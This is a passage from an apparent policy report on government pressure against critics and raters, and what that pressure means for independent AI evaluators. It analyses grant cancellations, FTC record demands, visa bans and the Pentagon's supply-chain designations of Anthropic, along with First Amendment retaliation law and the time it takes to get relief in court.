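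Neither ruling helps a recipient much when an agency ends a grant and cites the agency's priorities. The recipient then has to prove that the real reason was the recipient's opinions, and a clause allowing termination for convenience gives the agency an easy alternative explanation.

### Where a research group has to sue

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal district courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, often quickly. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In 2025, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court moved many grant disputes from the district courts to the Court of Federal Claims.

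In April, the Court voted five to four in *Department of Education v. California* to let the department keep withholding money from cancelled teacher-training grants, because the states were probably trying to enforce a contract. *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, in August, involved about $783 million in cancelled medical research grants. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on both halves of the case. She concluded that district courts could hear a challenge to the agency's guidance on what to fund, but that researchers who wanted the cancelled grants back probably had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. Both orders were provisional, but lower courts have to give them weight in similar cases.

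Suppose a six-person research group spends $1.2 million a year, gets $900,000 of that from one federal grant and has $300,000 in reserve. If the agency cancels the grant, the group runs out of money in four months. The government has 60 days to answer a complaint in the Court of Federal Claims, so half of those four months could pass before it had to reply. The court generally can't order the agency to resume the grant while the case continues. If the group wins a year or two later, it may recover some costs, but its researchers will have found other jobs.

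The group might also have to take its best argument, that officials punished it for its views, to a different court. The Court of Federal Claims can't award damages for violating the First Amendment, because the amendment doesn't itself promise anyone money. A district court can hear the claim, although the government will probably argue that it is really a contract dispute. Another statute generally prevents the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has a suit based on the same facts in another court. A small group may therefore have to choose which case to bring first, and it could lose months if it chooses badly.

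University researchers may be able to challenge cancelled grants in a way that an independent evaluator can't. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered several agencies, including the NSF, to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, and that August an appeals court refused to suspend the order. One reason was that the university had signed the grant agreements, so the researchers weren't suing over their own contracts. That reasoning wouldn't cover an evaluator that signs its own grant agreement.

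### What refusing public money protects

The sample evaluator has no US award for a federal agency to cancel. It could also refuse its foreign government contract, at a cost of 10% of its income. Refusing government money is fairly cheap for an organisation with rich private donors, but a six-person group whose main alternative funder is an AI company may reasonably prefer the grant. The evaluator's host would have to refuse government money too. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in a dispute over how the university was run. A privately funded team inside such a university could still lose its computers, administrators or students.

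None of this would have protected CPR, which lost money that foundations wanted to give it. Suppose the sample evaluator were Indian and the $28 million it gets from foundations came from the United States. It would depend on the permit for 70% of its income, close to CPR's share. If the ministry suspended the permit, the evaluator's $20 million reserve would cover the gap for less than nine months. If the reserve had also come from foreign gifts, the evaluator could use only $5 million of it, with permission, which would last about two months. To be safer, it would need customers abroad who pay for services, or Indian donors, who are probably fewer and have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with the government.

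Congress could try to copy India's permit law for foreign donations, and foreign donors' objections would be weaker because foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights abroad. The American recipient would still have its own rights, so officials couldn't lawfully refuse it a permit because they disliked its findings. A law that restricted every foreign gift above a certain size, whatever the recipient's opinions, would be harder to challenge and would hurt evaluators with foreign funders just as much.

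## Pressure on raters, accreditors and disinformation researchers

Officials can weaken a critic indirectly by putting pressure on the people it depends on. Since 2023 US officials have targeted disinformation researchers, a media watchdog, a company that rates news sites, university accreditors and the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Like AI evaluators, all of these make judgements that other people rely on. Courts blocked several of the demands that officials sent to these groups, but they have done much less to stop pressure on the groups' customers and hosts. AI evaluators are most exposed through the developers they test, because there are only a few developers and the government has other business with all of them.

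### A research group and its university

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied rumours and abuse on social media. During the 2020 election it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. In April 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed the observatory's records. According to The Washington Times, the committee wanted to know how far the executive branch had coerced or colluded with companies to censor lawful speech.

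Stanford handed over less than the committee wanted. Jordan (2023) gave it until 14 June to produce the rest and threatened enforcement. Conservative groups also sued the observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had colluded with the government in censorship. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that Stanford spent millions of dollars defending against the suits. Researchers at several universities told Michigan Public (2024) that answering lawsuits and congressional requests kept them from their main work. The observatory also struggled to raise money.

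By June 2024 most of the staff had left and the observatory had given up election research. Stanford denied dismantling the group and said its child safety work would continue. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!", as Jackson (2024) noted in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*. According to National Review, Jordan also told the observatory's lawyer that he still expected the documents. After the election team had gone, the defendants won one of the lawsuits, as the observatory's former research manager DiResta recounts in *Happy July 4 We Beat Stephen Miller in Court*.

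Stanford is one of the richest universities in the country and could have kept paying its lawyers. But a host university has to weigh supporting a team of eight against its other work, and a committee can keep adding to the university's costs while spending almost nothing itself. An evaluator inside a university would need administrators to keep deciding in its favour, whoever was in office.

### A watchdog's records

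Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that X was placing big companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers paused their spending. Elon Musk, who owns X, sued Media Matters, alleging that it had manipulated the site to produce those results. The Republican attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then demanded its records to look for fraud. A federal court in Washington blocked both demands, finding that they were probably retaliation for the reporting, and an appeals court upheld the ruling against Texas in 2025.

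On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent the group its own demand, saying it was investigating whether advertisers and outside groups had colluded to boycott certain media. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand covered the group's budgets, its contacts with anyone about labelling content as misinformation, and "all data sets and code" needed to replicate its studies of online advertising. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also leads the agency's current investigation of AI companies.

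Media Matters sued the FTC on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the agency has no authority over nonprofits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. On 15 August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand on First Amendment grounds. She found that Media Matters would probably prove that the FTC would not have sent it without a retaliatory motive.

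The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend her order and lost by two votes to one. People who receive such a demand normally can't challenge it until the agency asks a court to enforce it, but the legal blog Notice & Comment explains that earlier decisions in Washington allow some First Amendment challenges sooner. The majority also observed that the demand didn't say which law Media Matters might have broken. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that Judge Justin Walker dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse". The FTC warned that the ruling could hamper government investigations in general. That is a fair concern, since almost every company under investigation would like to sue first, but few have evidence like the agency head's promise to go after people who are "targeting disinformation".

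In April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand. When the two sides dropped the case in May, the agency confirmed that Media Matters was not currently a target and agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The Supreme Court's ruling for First Choice, the pregnancy-centre group, had also just strengthened Media Matters' position, as Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*. But this near-complete victory could not reverse the layoffs and cutbacks Media Matters had already made in 2024, partly because of the cost of fighting Musk.

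### A rater's customers

NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Advertisers use the scores to decide which sites to avoid. Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The FTC sent letters to NewsGuard and Media Matters on the same day, and MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports 17 recipients in all.

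The demand to NewsGuard covered nearly every document the company had produced since its founding in 2018, including reporters' notes and customer names. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company handed over more than 40,000 pages, and that its legal costs approached 30% of what it earns from advertising clients. The complaint cites an April 2025 interview in which Ferguson said regulators can investigate and "cost you a lot of money" even if they eventually lose.

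The FTC also had power over NewsGuard's customers. Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest companies that buy advertising for other businesses, needed the FTC's approval to merge. In June 2025 the agency proposed to approve the merger if the new company stopped steering advertisements away from publishers because of their politics. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, complained that this wording still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The final order, in September, bars Omnicom from using services that judge "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", as NewsGuard does, for any advertiser that hasn't expressly asked for one.

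In April 2026 the FTC obtained similar terms from WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. After a later settlement with Havas, it announced that all "Big Six" advertising groups were under such orders. By then it had withdrawn its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the April settlements had resolved the matter. In the next ruling, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the merger terms because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the kind of harm it had suffered, Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

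The FTC gave up its demand for NewsGuard's records but kept its orders restricting the companies that buy NewsGuard's ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* calls these restrictions the "deeper architecture of coercion". NewsGuard is not a party to the orders, and the advertising groups that are had little reason to defend a supplier because they wanted a merger approved or a lawsuit settled. One long-standing client also told NewsGuard that it would not renew because recent developments called for "a more cautious approach".

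President Trump used a similar method against the firms that advise investors how to vote their shares. His order of 11 December 2025 names two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisory Firms* (2025) quotes his objection that both are foreign-owned and together control more than 90% of the market. In the order, he also accuses them of promoting diversity and environmental policies at the expense of returns.

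The order directs several agencies to investigate the two firms, which the FTC had already begun to do, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Trump Order on Proxy Advisers and Shareholder Proposals*. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission must also examine whether the firms' clients, investment managers, breach their legal duties by following advice based on such policies. Managers can avoid that scrutiny by dropping the adviser.

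Both firms had begun to change their practices before Trump signed the order, according to Huber, Rosemergy and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors*. ISS had stopped considering diversity when it advised on votes for American directors, and Glass Lewis had said it would stop issuing a single set of house recommendations by 2027. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that would have made the firms attach warnings to some of their advice. Florida's attorney general has sued them too, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals*. No court appears to have ruled on the president's order.

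### Visas

On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans. It accused them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with regulation, according to Saudi Gazette (2025). The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Another, Clare Melford, leads the Global Disinformation Index, a British rater that had received an FTC demand on the same day as NewsGuard. The bans stopped four of the five from visiting the United States. The fifth, Imran Ahmed, already lived there, so he faced detention and deportation. He was a permanent resident with an American wife and child.

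Ahmed, a Briton, founded the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that publishes research on hate and misinformation on social media. Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a clause that lets the government deport a noncitizen whose presence or activities could seriously harm foreign policy. The clause generally can't be used over speech that would be lawful for an American, unless the secretary personally finds a compelling foreign-policy interest. Ahmed sued on 24 December, and the next day a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). There appears to have been no final ruling since.

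A coalition of technology researchers then challenged the wider visa policy, arguing that it chilled independent research. Another federal judge suspended the policy while that case continues. According to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*, the coalition says officials targeted work including misinformation research, "trust and safety" work at online companies, and related research on technology policy. Some AI evaluators would fit that description, particularly those who used to work on preventing misuse at an AI company.

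Someone applying from abroad has much less protection than Ahmed, because American courts rarely review a consul's refusal of a visa. Officials could also weaken an evaluator gradually without deporting anyone. If the sample evaluator's 20 foreign staff all hold H-1B visas, which last up to three years at a time, about seven need a renewal each year.

### Official recognition

University accreditors are private bodies that check whether colleges meet academic standards. Students can spend federal loans and grants only at colleges whose accreditor the education secretary recognises, so colleges soon leave an accreditor that loses recognition. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the secretary to hold accreditors to account, if necessary by ending their recognition. His reasons were that accreditors had approved colleges with poor results and that some had required diversity policies he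 considered unlawful discrimination. He also told the secretary to recognise new accreditors and make it easier for colleges to switch.

The order singled out the bodies that accredit law and medical schools. The main medical-school accreditor dropped its diversity requirement within a month, and the law-school accreditor extended the suspension of its own requirement. In June the Education Department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had violated civil-rights law, and the accreditor issued Columbia a formal warning. No court appears to have ruled on the order. The accreditors had little incentive to challenge it, since that would have meant suing the department that decides whether they can operate.

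Ending the recognition of an accreditor can be justified. In 2016 the Obama administration withdrew it from one that had approved several failing for-profit college chains. But the first Trump administration restored it in 2018, and the Biden administration ended it again in 2022. Colleges that relied on this accreditor saw its status change three times in six years.

### The officials' case

Private raters can exercise something close to public power, and the people they judge can't vote them out. A small publisher that one advertising group shuts out can normally turn to a rival, but not if all the large groups follow the same standard. The FTC alleges that from 2018 the groups agreed through their trade associations on a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that raters' labels then helped to cut off publishers. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such agreements. Ferguson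 defended the Omnicom terms as a "rare instance" in which a history of collusion justified them, according to MLex's *Omnicom-IPG consent decree behavioral remedy is appropriate, US FTC's Ferguson says* (2025). The two voting advisers can likewise sway elections at thousands of companies without owning the shares, and accreditors control access to more than $100 billion a year in federal student aid.

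The officials also object to raters working with the government. NewsGuard has had a Pentagon contract, and the Global Disinformation Index has received money from the State Department. The First Amendment forbids the government to order the removal of lawful speech, and Jordan's committee argues that the government got round this by leaving the job to researchers. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023) says that large platforms moderated content based on reports that Stanford staff had logged in a shared system. A person whose post disappears after a private researcher reports it has no official order to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs couldn't show that those contacts had harmed them, so the Court did not decide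 whether the contacts were lawful.

These are good reasons to forbid agreements between competing advertising groups and to make raters disclose their dealings with officials, but they don't explain why the FTC needed reporters' notes from a company that says it has less than 0.1% of the market for such tools. The remedy is also odd, because the agency objected to the advertising groups following a common standard and then imposed one on all six.

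An earlier dispute over credit ratings shows how hard it can be to tell a deserved lawsuit from a vindictive one. Standard & Poor's gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. The Obama administration sued the company over those ratings in February 2013, 18 months after the company had downgraded the credit of the United States. Standard & Poor's called the suit retaliation, but formally retracted that accusation when it settled for $1.375 billion in 2015. The government had a real case, but it sued the only large agency that had downgraded it, and other raters could have concluded that a downgrade might lead to a lawsuit.

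AI evaluators should expect both of the officials' arguments. A warning from an evaluator could delay a product that millions of people want. If an evaluator privately urged a company to hold back a model at an official's request, critics could describe the evaluator much as Jordan described Stanford. The evaluator would be in a stronger position if it published the finding and disclosed the request.

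### Which routes reach an AI evaluator

| Route | Used against | Does it reach an AI evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for its records | Stanford, Media Matters, NewsGuard | Yes, and the FTC reportedly plans to send some to AI organisations |
| Its host university | Stanford | Only if it has one |
| Its customers | NewsGuard, the voting advisers | Yes, through the developers that give it access |
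| Its staff's visas | Ahmed | Yes, if it employs noncitizens |
| Its official recognition | University accreditors | Not yet, because nobody licenses AI evaluators |

The developers are in much the same position as the advertising groups. Six of them signed the White House accord, and the FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company settled, the agency could ask for a say in who evaluates the company's models. There is a precedent in the FTC's 2019 privacy order against Facebook, which requires an outside assessor whom the agency must approve. A settlement could, for example, exclude evaluators with ties to "advocacy groups" without naming METR.

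An excluded evaluator might find it even harder to sue than NewsGuard has. NewsGuard can cite lost contracts, but METR takes no money from developers, so it would lose only its access. It could still publish, and it could test models whose weights anyone can download, but it would learn little about the unreleased systems that worry it most.

Evaluators also don't sell a shared blocklist to competing companies, so the FTC's collusion argument mostly doesn't apply to them today. It could start to apply if the developers agreed among themselves on what they want from evaluators, as a White House official suggested in September. If all six chose the same evaluator and held back models that failed its evaluation, a later FTC chairman could describe the arrangement in almost the same words that Ferguson's agency used about the advertising groups.

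## Telling oversight from retaliation, and what courts have stopped

Officials may investigate a critic that has broken the law, but they may not punish it for its criticism. When officials have named a critic and cited its views as their reason for acting against it, American judges have usually ruled against the officials, sometimes within a day. Critics have a harder time in court when officials can give another reason. In 2026 one federal court found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic with one sanction. A month later, another court upheld a second sanction that the Pentagon had imposed on the company the same day as the first.

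### The case for oversight

A charity's tax exemption is a kind of public subsidy, as the Supreme Court said in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), when it ruled unanimously that Congress could decline to subsidise a charity's lobbying. If all the sample evaluator's individual donors save 35 cents in tax for each dollar they give, the Treasury gives up $2.8 million a year on their $8 million in gifts. Other taxpayers cover that and can reasonably expect someone to check that the money pays for research.

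Disclosure also helps citizens judge advocates. If an evaluator recommended licences for frontier models, a senator would want to know whether the evaluator's main funder owned shares in a company that licensing would shield from competitors. The recommendation might still be right, but the senator would have reason to check the evidence more carefully.

Criticizing officials does not make a group immune from the law. Otherwise, a group that expected an audit could avoid it by denouncing the tax commissioner first. An evaluator that let a dangerous model's weights leak should face an investigation even if it had just embarrassed the president.

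### Five questions

An outsider who knows only that an agency is investigating one of its critics can't tell whether the investigation is oversight or retaliation. Five questions usually help distinguish the two. They aren't a legal test, but judges look at much of the same evidence.

Two episodes show how to apply these questions. The first began in New York in 2017, under a Democratic governor, when the state's financial regulator started investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some of the policies illegally covered intentional shootings. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the head of the regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The NRA alleges that she also privately told Lloyd's of London that she would be lenient about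 the insurer's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

The second is President Trump's order of 6 March 2025 against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He told agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose any business with the firm.

| Question | New York and the NRA | Trump and Perkins Coie |
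|---|---|---|
| Did a general rule or a named target come first? | A general rule, the state's insurance law | A named target |
| Did the action follow a critical statement? | The investigation began before Parkland; the pressure on insurers came after it | Not closely, but the order cited the firm's work for Clinton |
| Are similar groups with other views treated alike? | The NRA says Vullo ignored similar policies endorsed by other groups | No; Trump dropped a similar order against a firm that made a deal with him |
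| Is there specific evidence of a breach? | Yes; insurers admitted violations and paid more than $13 million | No agency had found one |
| Did officials keep to normal procedures? | For the fines, yes; for the alleged offer to Lloyd's, no | No; the firm got no notice or hearing |

The answers for Perkins Coie almost all suggest retaliation. Those for New York are split. An official can do several different things in one dispute, as Vullo did, so it is better to ask the questions about each official act separately than to add up the answers for the whole dispute. The fines look like ordinary enforcement of a real rule. The alleged offer to Lloyd's looks like punishment, because she would have been trading leniency for the isolation of a group whose politics she opposed.

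Some of the questions work badly for evaluators. A group that publishes critical findings every month will always have published some shortly before an audit, so timing proves little. Comparison is also difficult because there are so few evaluators. If ten of them each faced the average charity's audit risk of about 1 in 770 a year, there would be an audit among them roughly once in 77 years. Three in one year would be very hard to explain as chance, though audits aren't random, and nobody would notice the pattern unless the evaluators told one another. Outsiders can't answer any of the five questions for the IRS's latest criminal investigations, because the subjects are still unknown.

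### What a retaliation claim must prove

A group that sues over retaliation must prove that it engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects, that officials did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for what they did. If the group proves all three, the government has to show that it would have taken the same action anyway, not just that it could have.

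Suppose an agency cancels an evaluator's grant a week after the evaluator gives the Senate unwelcome testimony. The agency will probably win a retaliation suit if it can show that it cancelled every grant in that field on the same day. Showing only that the grant agreement allowed cancellation at any time doesn't answer the claim, because the evaluator is disputing the agency's motive, not its power to cancel.

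An evaluator should easily meet the first requirement, since published research on AI risk is plainly protected speech. Most insults don't meet the second, because officials are free to criticise people. The Defense Department's post about effective altruism would therefore probably not support a lawsuit on its own. The third is usually the hardest to meet, because officials rarely put a bad motive in writing.

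Two further rules favour the government. Under *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), someone who claims that officials brought about a prosecution in retaliation must show that the charge lacked probable cause. One real offence can therefore defeat the claim, even if the officials were looking for an excuse. Courts also defer more to the government when it acts as an employer or a customer. They weigh a contractor's speech against the agency's need to get its work done, under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An evaluator with a federal testing contract would find it harder to challenge the loss of that contract than to challenge a tax audit.

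These protections also apply when officials target a speaker by pressuring somebody else. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private parties to punish or suppress views they dislike. The Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, because the case had not reached trial. It considered Vullo's power over the insurers, her tone, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences. Even though the insurers had broken the law and Vullo could fine them for it, she couldn't use the threat of fines to make them abandon the NRA.

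Officials can still try to persuade. A White House aide who tells OpenAI that METR is biased is giving an opinion. If the aide adds that the FTC would treat a company with a different evaluator more leniently, that is very close to what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. METR would have to learn of the conversation before it could challenge it in court, and OpenAI would have little reason to report it.

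### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended limits on such uses in an essay and an interview. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

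The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he made two formal designations under separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
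|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim relief | Injunction on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

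The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that argument, because Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

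The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. She concluded that officials had acted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She also ruled that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

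The appeals court considered the other designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. He also wrote that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because the company had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

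Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion or deceit, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress didn't intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

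The two courts could disagree about the legal definitions without contradicting each other, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the narrower definition. Their accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile. Timing doesn't settle the motive, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the policy in the same statement. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term isn't speech, even when the company explains its principles while refusing. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

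Katsas's explanation is convincing as a reason to stop buying Claude, but less so as a reason to label the company a security risk, since the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. It also doesn't account for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors, which Lin reviewed and Katsas did not.

Such a ban would be disastrous for an AI evaluator because several leading developers sell to the military. Lin's ruling is therefore valuable to evaluators, while Katsas's is a warning about disputes over terms. Suppose officials offer an evaluator access to the government's classified benchmarks on the condition that they can approve everything it publishes about the benchmarks. The evaluator refuses and complains to the press, and the officials cut it off. They could say, as the Pentagon did, that they were responding to the refusal and not the complaint.

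The second designation was still in force in early December 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided on the request.

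### The law firms and Harvard

Trump issued similar orders against several other law firms in 2025. Four firms sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Four different judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, permanently blocked the orders between 2 May and 27 June. The government appealed all four rulings. These cases were easier than Anthropic's because Trump had put his objections to the firms' clients, lawyers and causes in the orders themselves. The government also had no contract term to point to, and it could hardly argue that a tax or corporate lawyer at the same firm endangered national security.

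Harvard's case is closer to Anthropic's because it also began with a refusal. In April 2025 the administration demanded changes to the university's governance, hiring and admissions, including an outside audit of the range of viewpoints among its students and staff. Harvard publicly refused on 14 April, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants. Officials said they were acting against antisemitism on campus.

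On 3 September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unconstitutional retaliation. She accepted that Harvard had a problem with antisemitism and should have dealt with it better, but she found little connection between that problem and the research the government had stopped funding. Officials had also skipped the steps that civil-rights law requires before an agency cuts off money, including a hearing and a report to Congress. On the fourth and fifth questions, then, there was some evidence of a breach but almost none that officials had followed a normal procedure. The government appealed that December.

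Harvard's refusal was protected because the government was demanding a say in what the university taught and whom it hired to teach. A demand that an evaluator soften a finding or dismiss a researcher for her opinions would be similar. The Pentagon wanted a say in how it could use a product it was buying, which would be more like an agency making demands about how it may use testing software it has bought from an evaluator.

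Burroughs also decided that a district court could hear Harvard's First Amendment claims even though they concerned cancelled grants, which makes it easier for research groups to choose a court. But because of the Supreme Court's order two weeks earlier in the medical-research dispute, she declined to hear Harvard's argument that the terminations were arbitrary.

### How long relief takes

Days in the table run from the filing of each lawsuit. "First relief" means the first order that stopped at least part of what officials were doing.

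| Case | First relief | Final ruling by the same court |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner & Block | Same day | 56 days, won |
| WilmerHale | Same day | 60 days, won |
| Perkins Coie | 1 day | 52 days, won |
| Susman Godfrey | 4 days | 77 days, won |
| Anthropic, in California | 17 days | 171 days, mostly won |
| Media Matters against the FTC | 53 days | None; the FTC gave up after about ten months |
| Harvard, over its grants | 135 days | 135 days, mostly won |
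| Anthropic, in Washington | None | 200 days, lost |
| NRA against Vullo | None | No trial; an appeals court ended the damages claim after seven years |

Law firms have advantages in getting to court quickly. A nonprofit evaluator should probably expect to wait weeks for initial relief, and it might get none. When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's second designation, the judges accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the military's needs during a war, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. By that reasoning, financial harm to a 40-million-dollar nonprofit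 would count for less than harm to a company with billions in revenue.

Suppose officials threaten the sample evaluator's main foundation, which stops paying until the evaluator wins in court. The evaluator loses $24 million a year, or about $66,000 a day. If it wins after 17 days, it loses just over $1 million. If the foundation waits for a final ruling and that takes 171 days, as it did in California, the evaluator loses about $11 million. After another $2 million in legal bills, it would have less than $7 million of its $20 million reserve left. If the foundation also waited for the appeals, the reserve would probably run out before they ended.

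### Why winning can still leave a group weakened

A judge can order an agency to lift a ban, but the order doesn't bind donors, customers or developers, who may still stay away. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's business still grew after the March injunction, but it had a product that customers badly wanted. An evaluator may find it harder to recover, because it mostly offers developers scrutiny.

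Officials who lose under one law can also try another. After the March injunction, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban on Anthropic still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The second designation did remain in force, and Lin had no power to review it. Harvard had to sue again in May 2025, when the government tried to stop it from enrolling foreign students. It won a temporary order within a day, but a small evaluator could not keep paying for new lawsuits.

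A group that wins a retaliation case will rarely get compensation. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. People can bring such suits against state officials, but in July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. The NRA therefore got no money from her, despite having won a unanimous Supreme Court decision. A state official who did the same thing today would have trouble using that defence, since the Court has made the rule clear.

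An evaluator that wins in court might recover some of its legal fees from the federal government under the Equal Access to Justice Act, which covers charities with up to 500 employees. But the government can avoid paying if its position was "substantially justified". The Act also usually caps the hourly rate it reimburses far below what a large law firm charges.

The court record also leaves out everyone who gave in. Nine large law firms made deals with Trump in 2025 instead of suing, and promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported. They had excellent lawyers and probably expected to win. Paul Weiss, the first to settle, told its staff that Trump's order against the firm could have destroyed it, because clients would have left even if the firm had won in court.

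## Choosing a legal form, funders and a location

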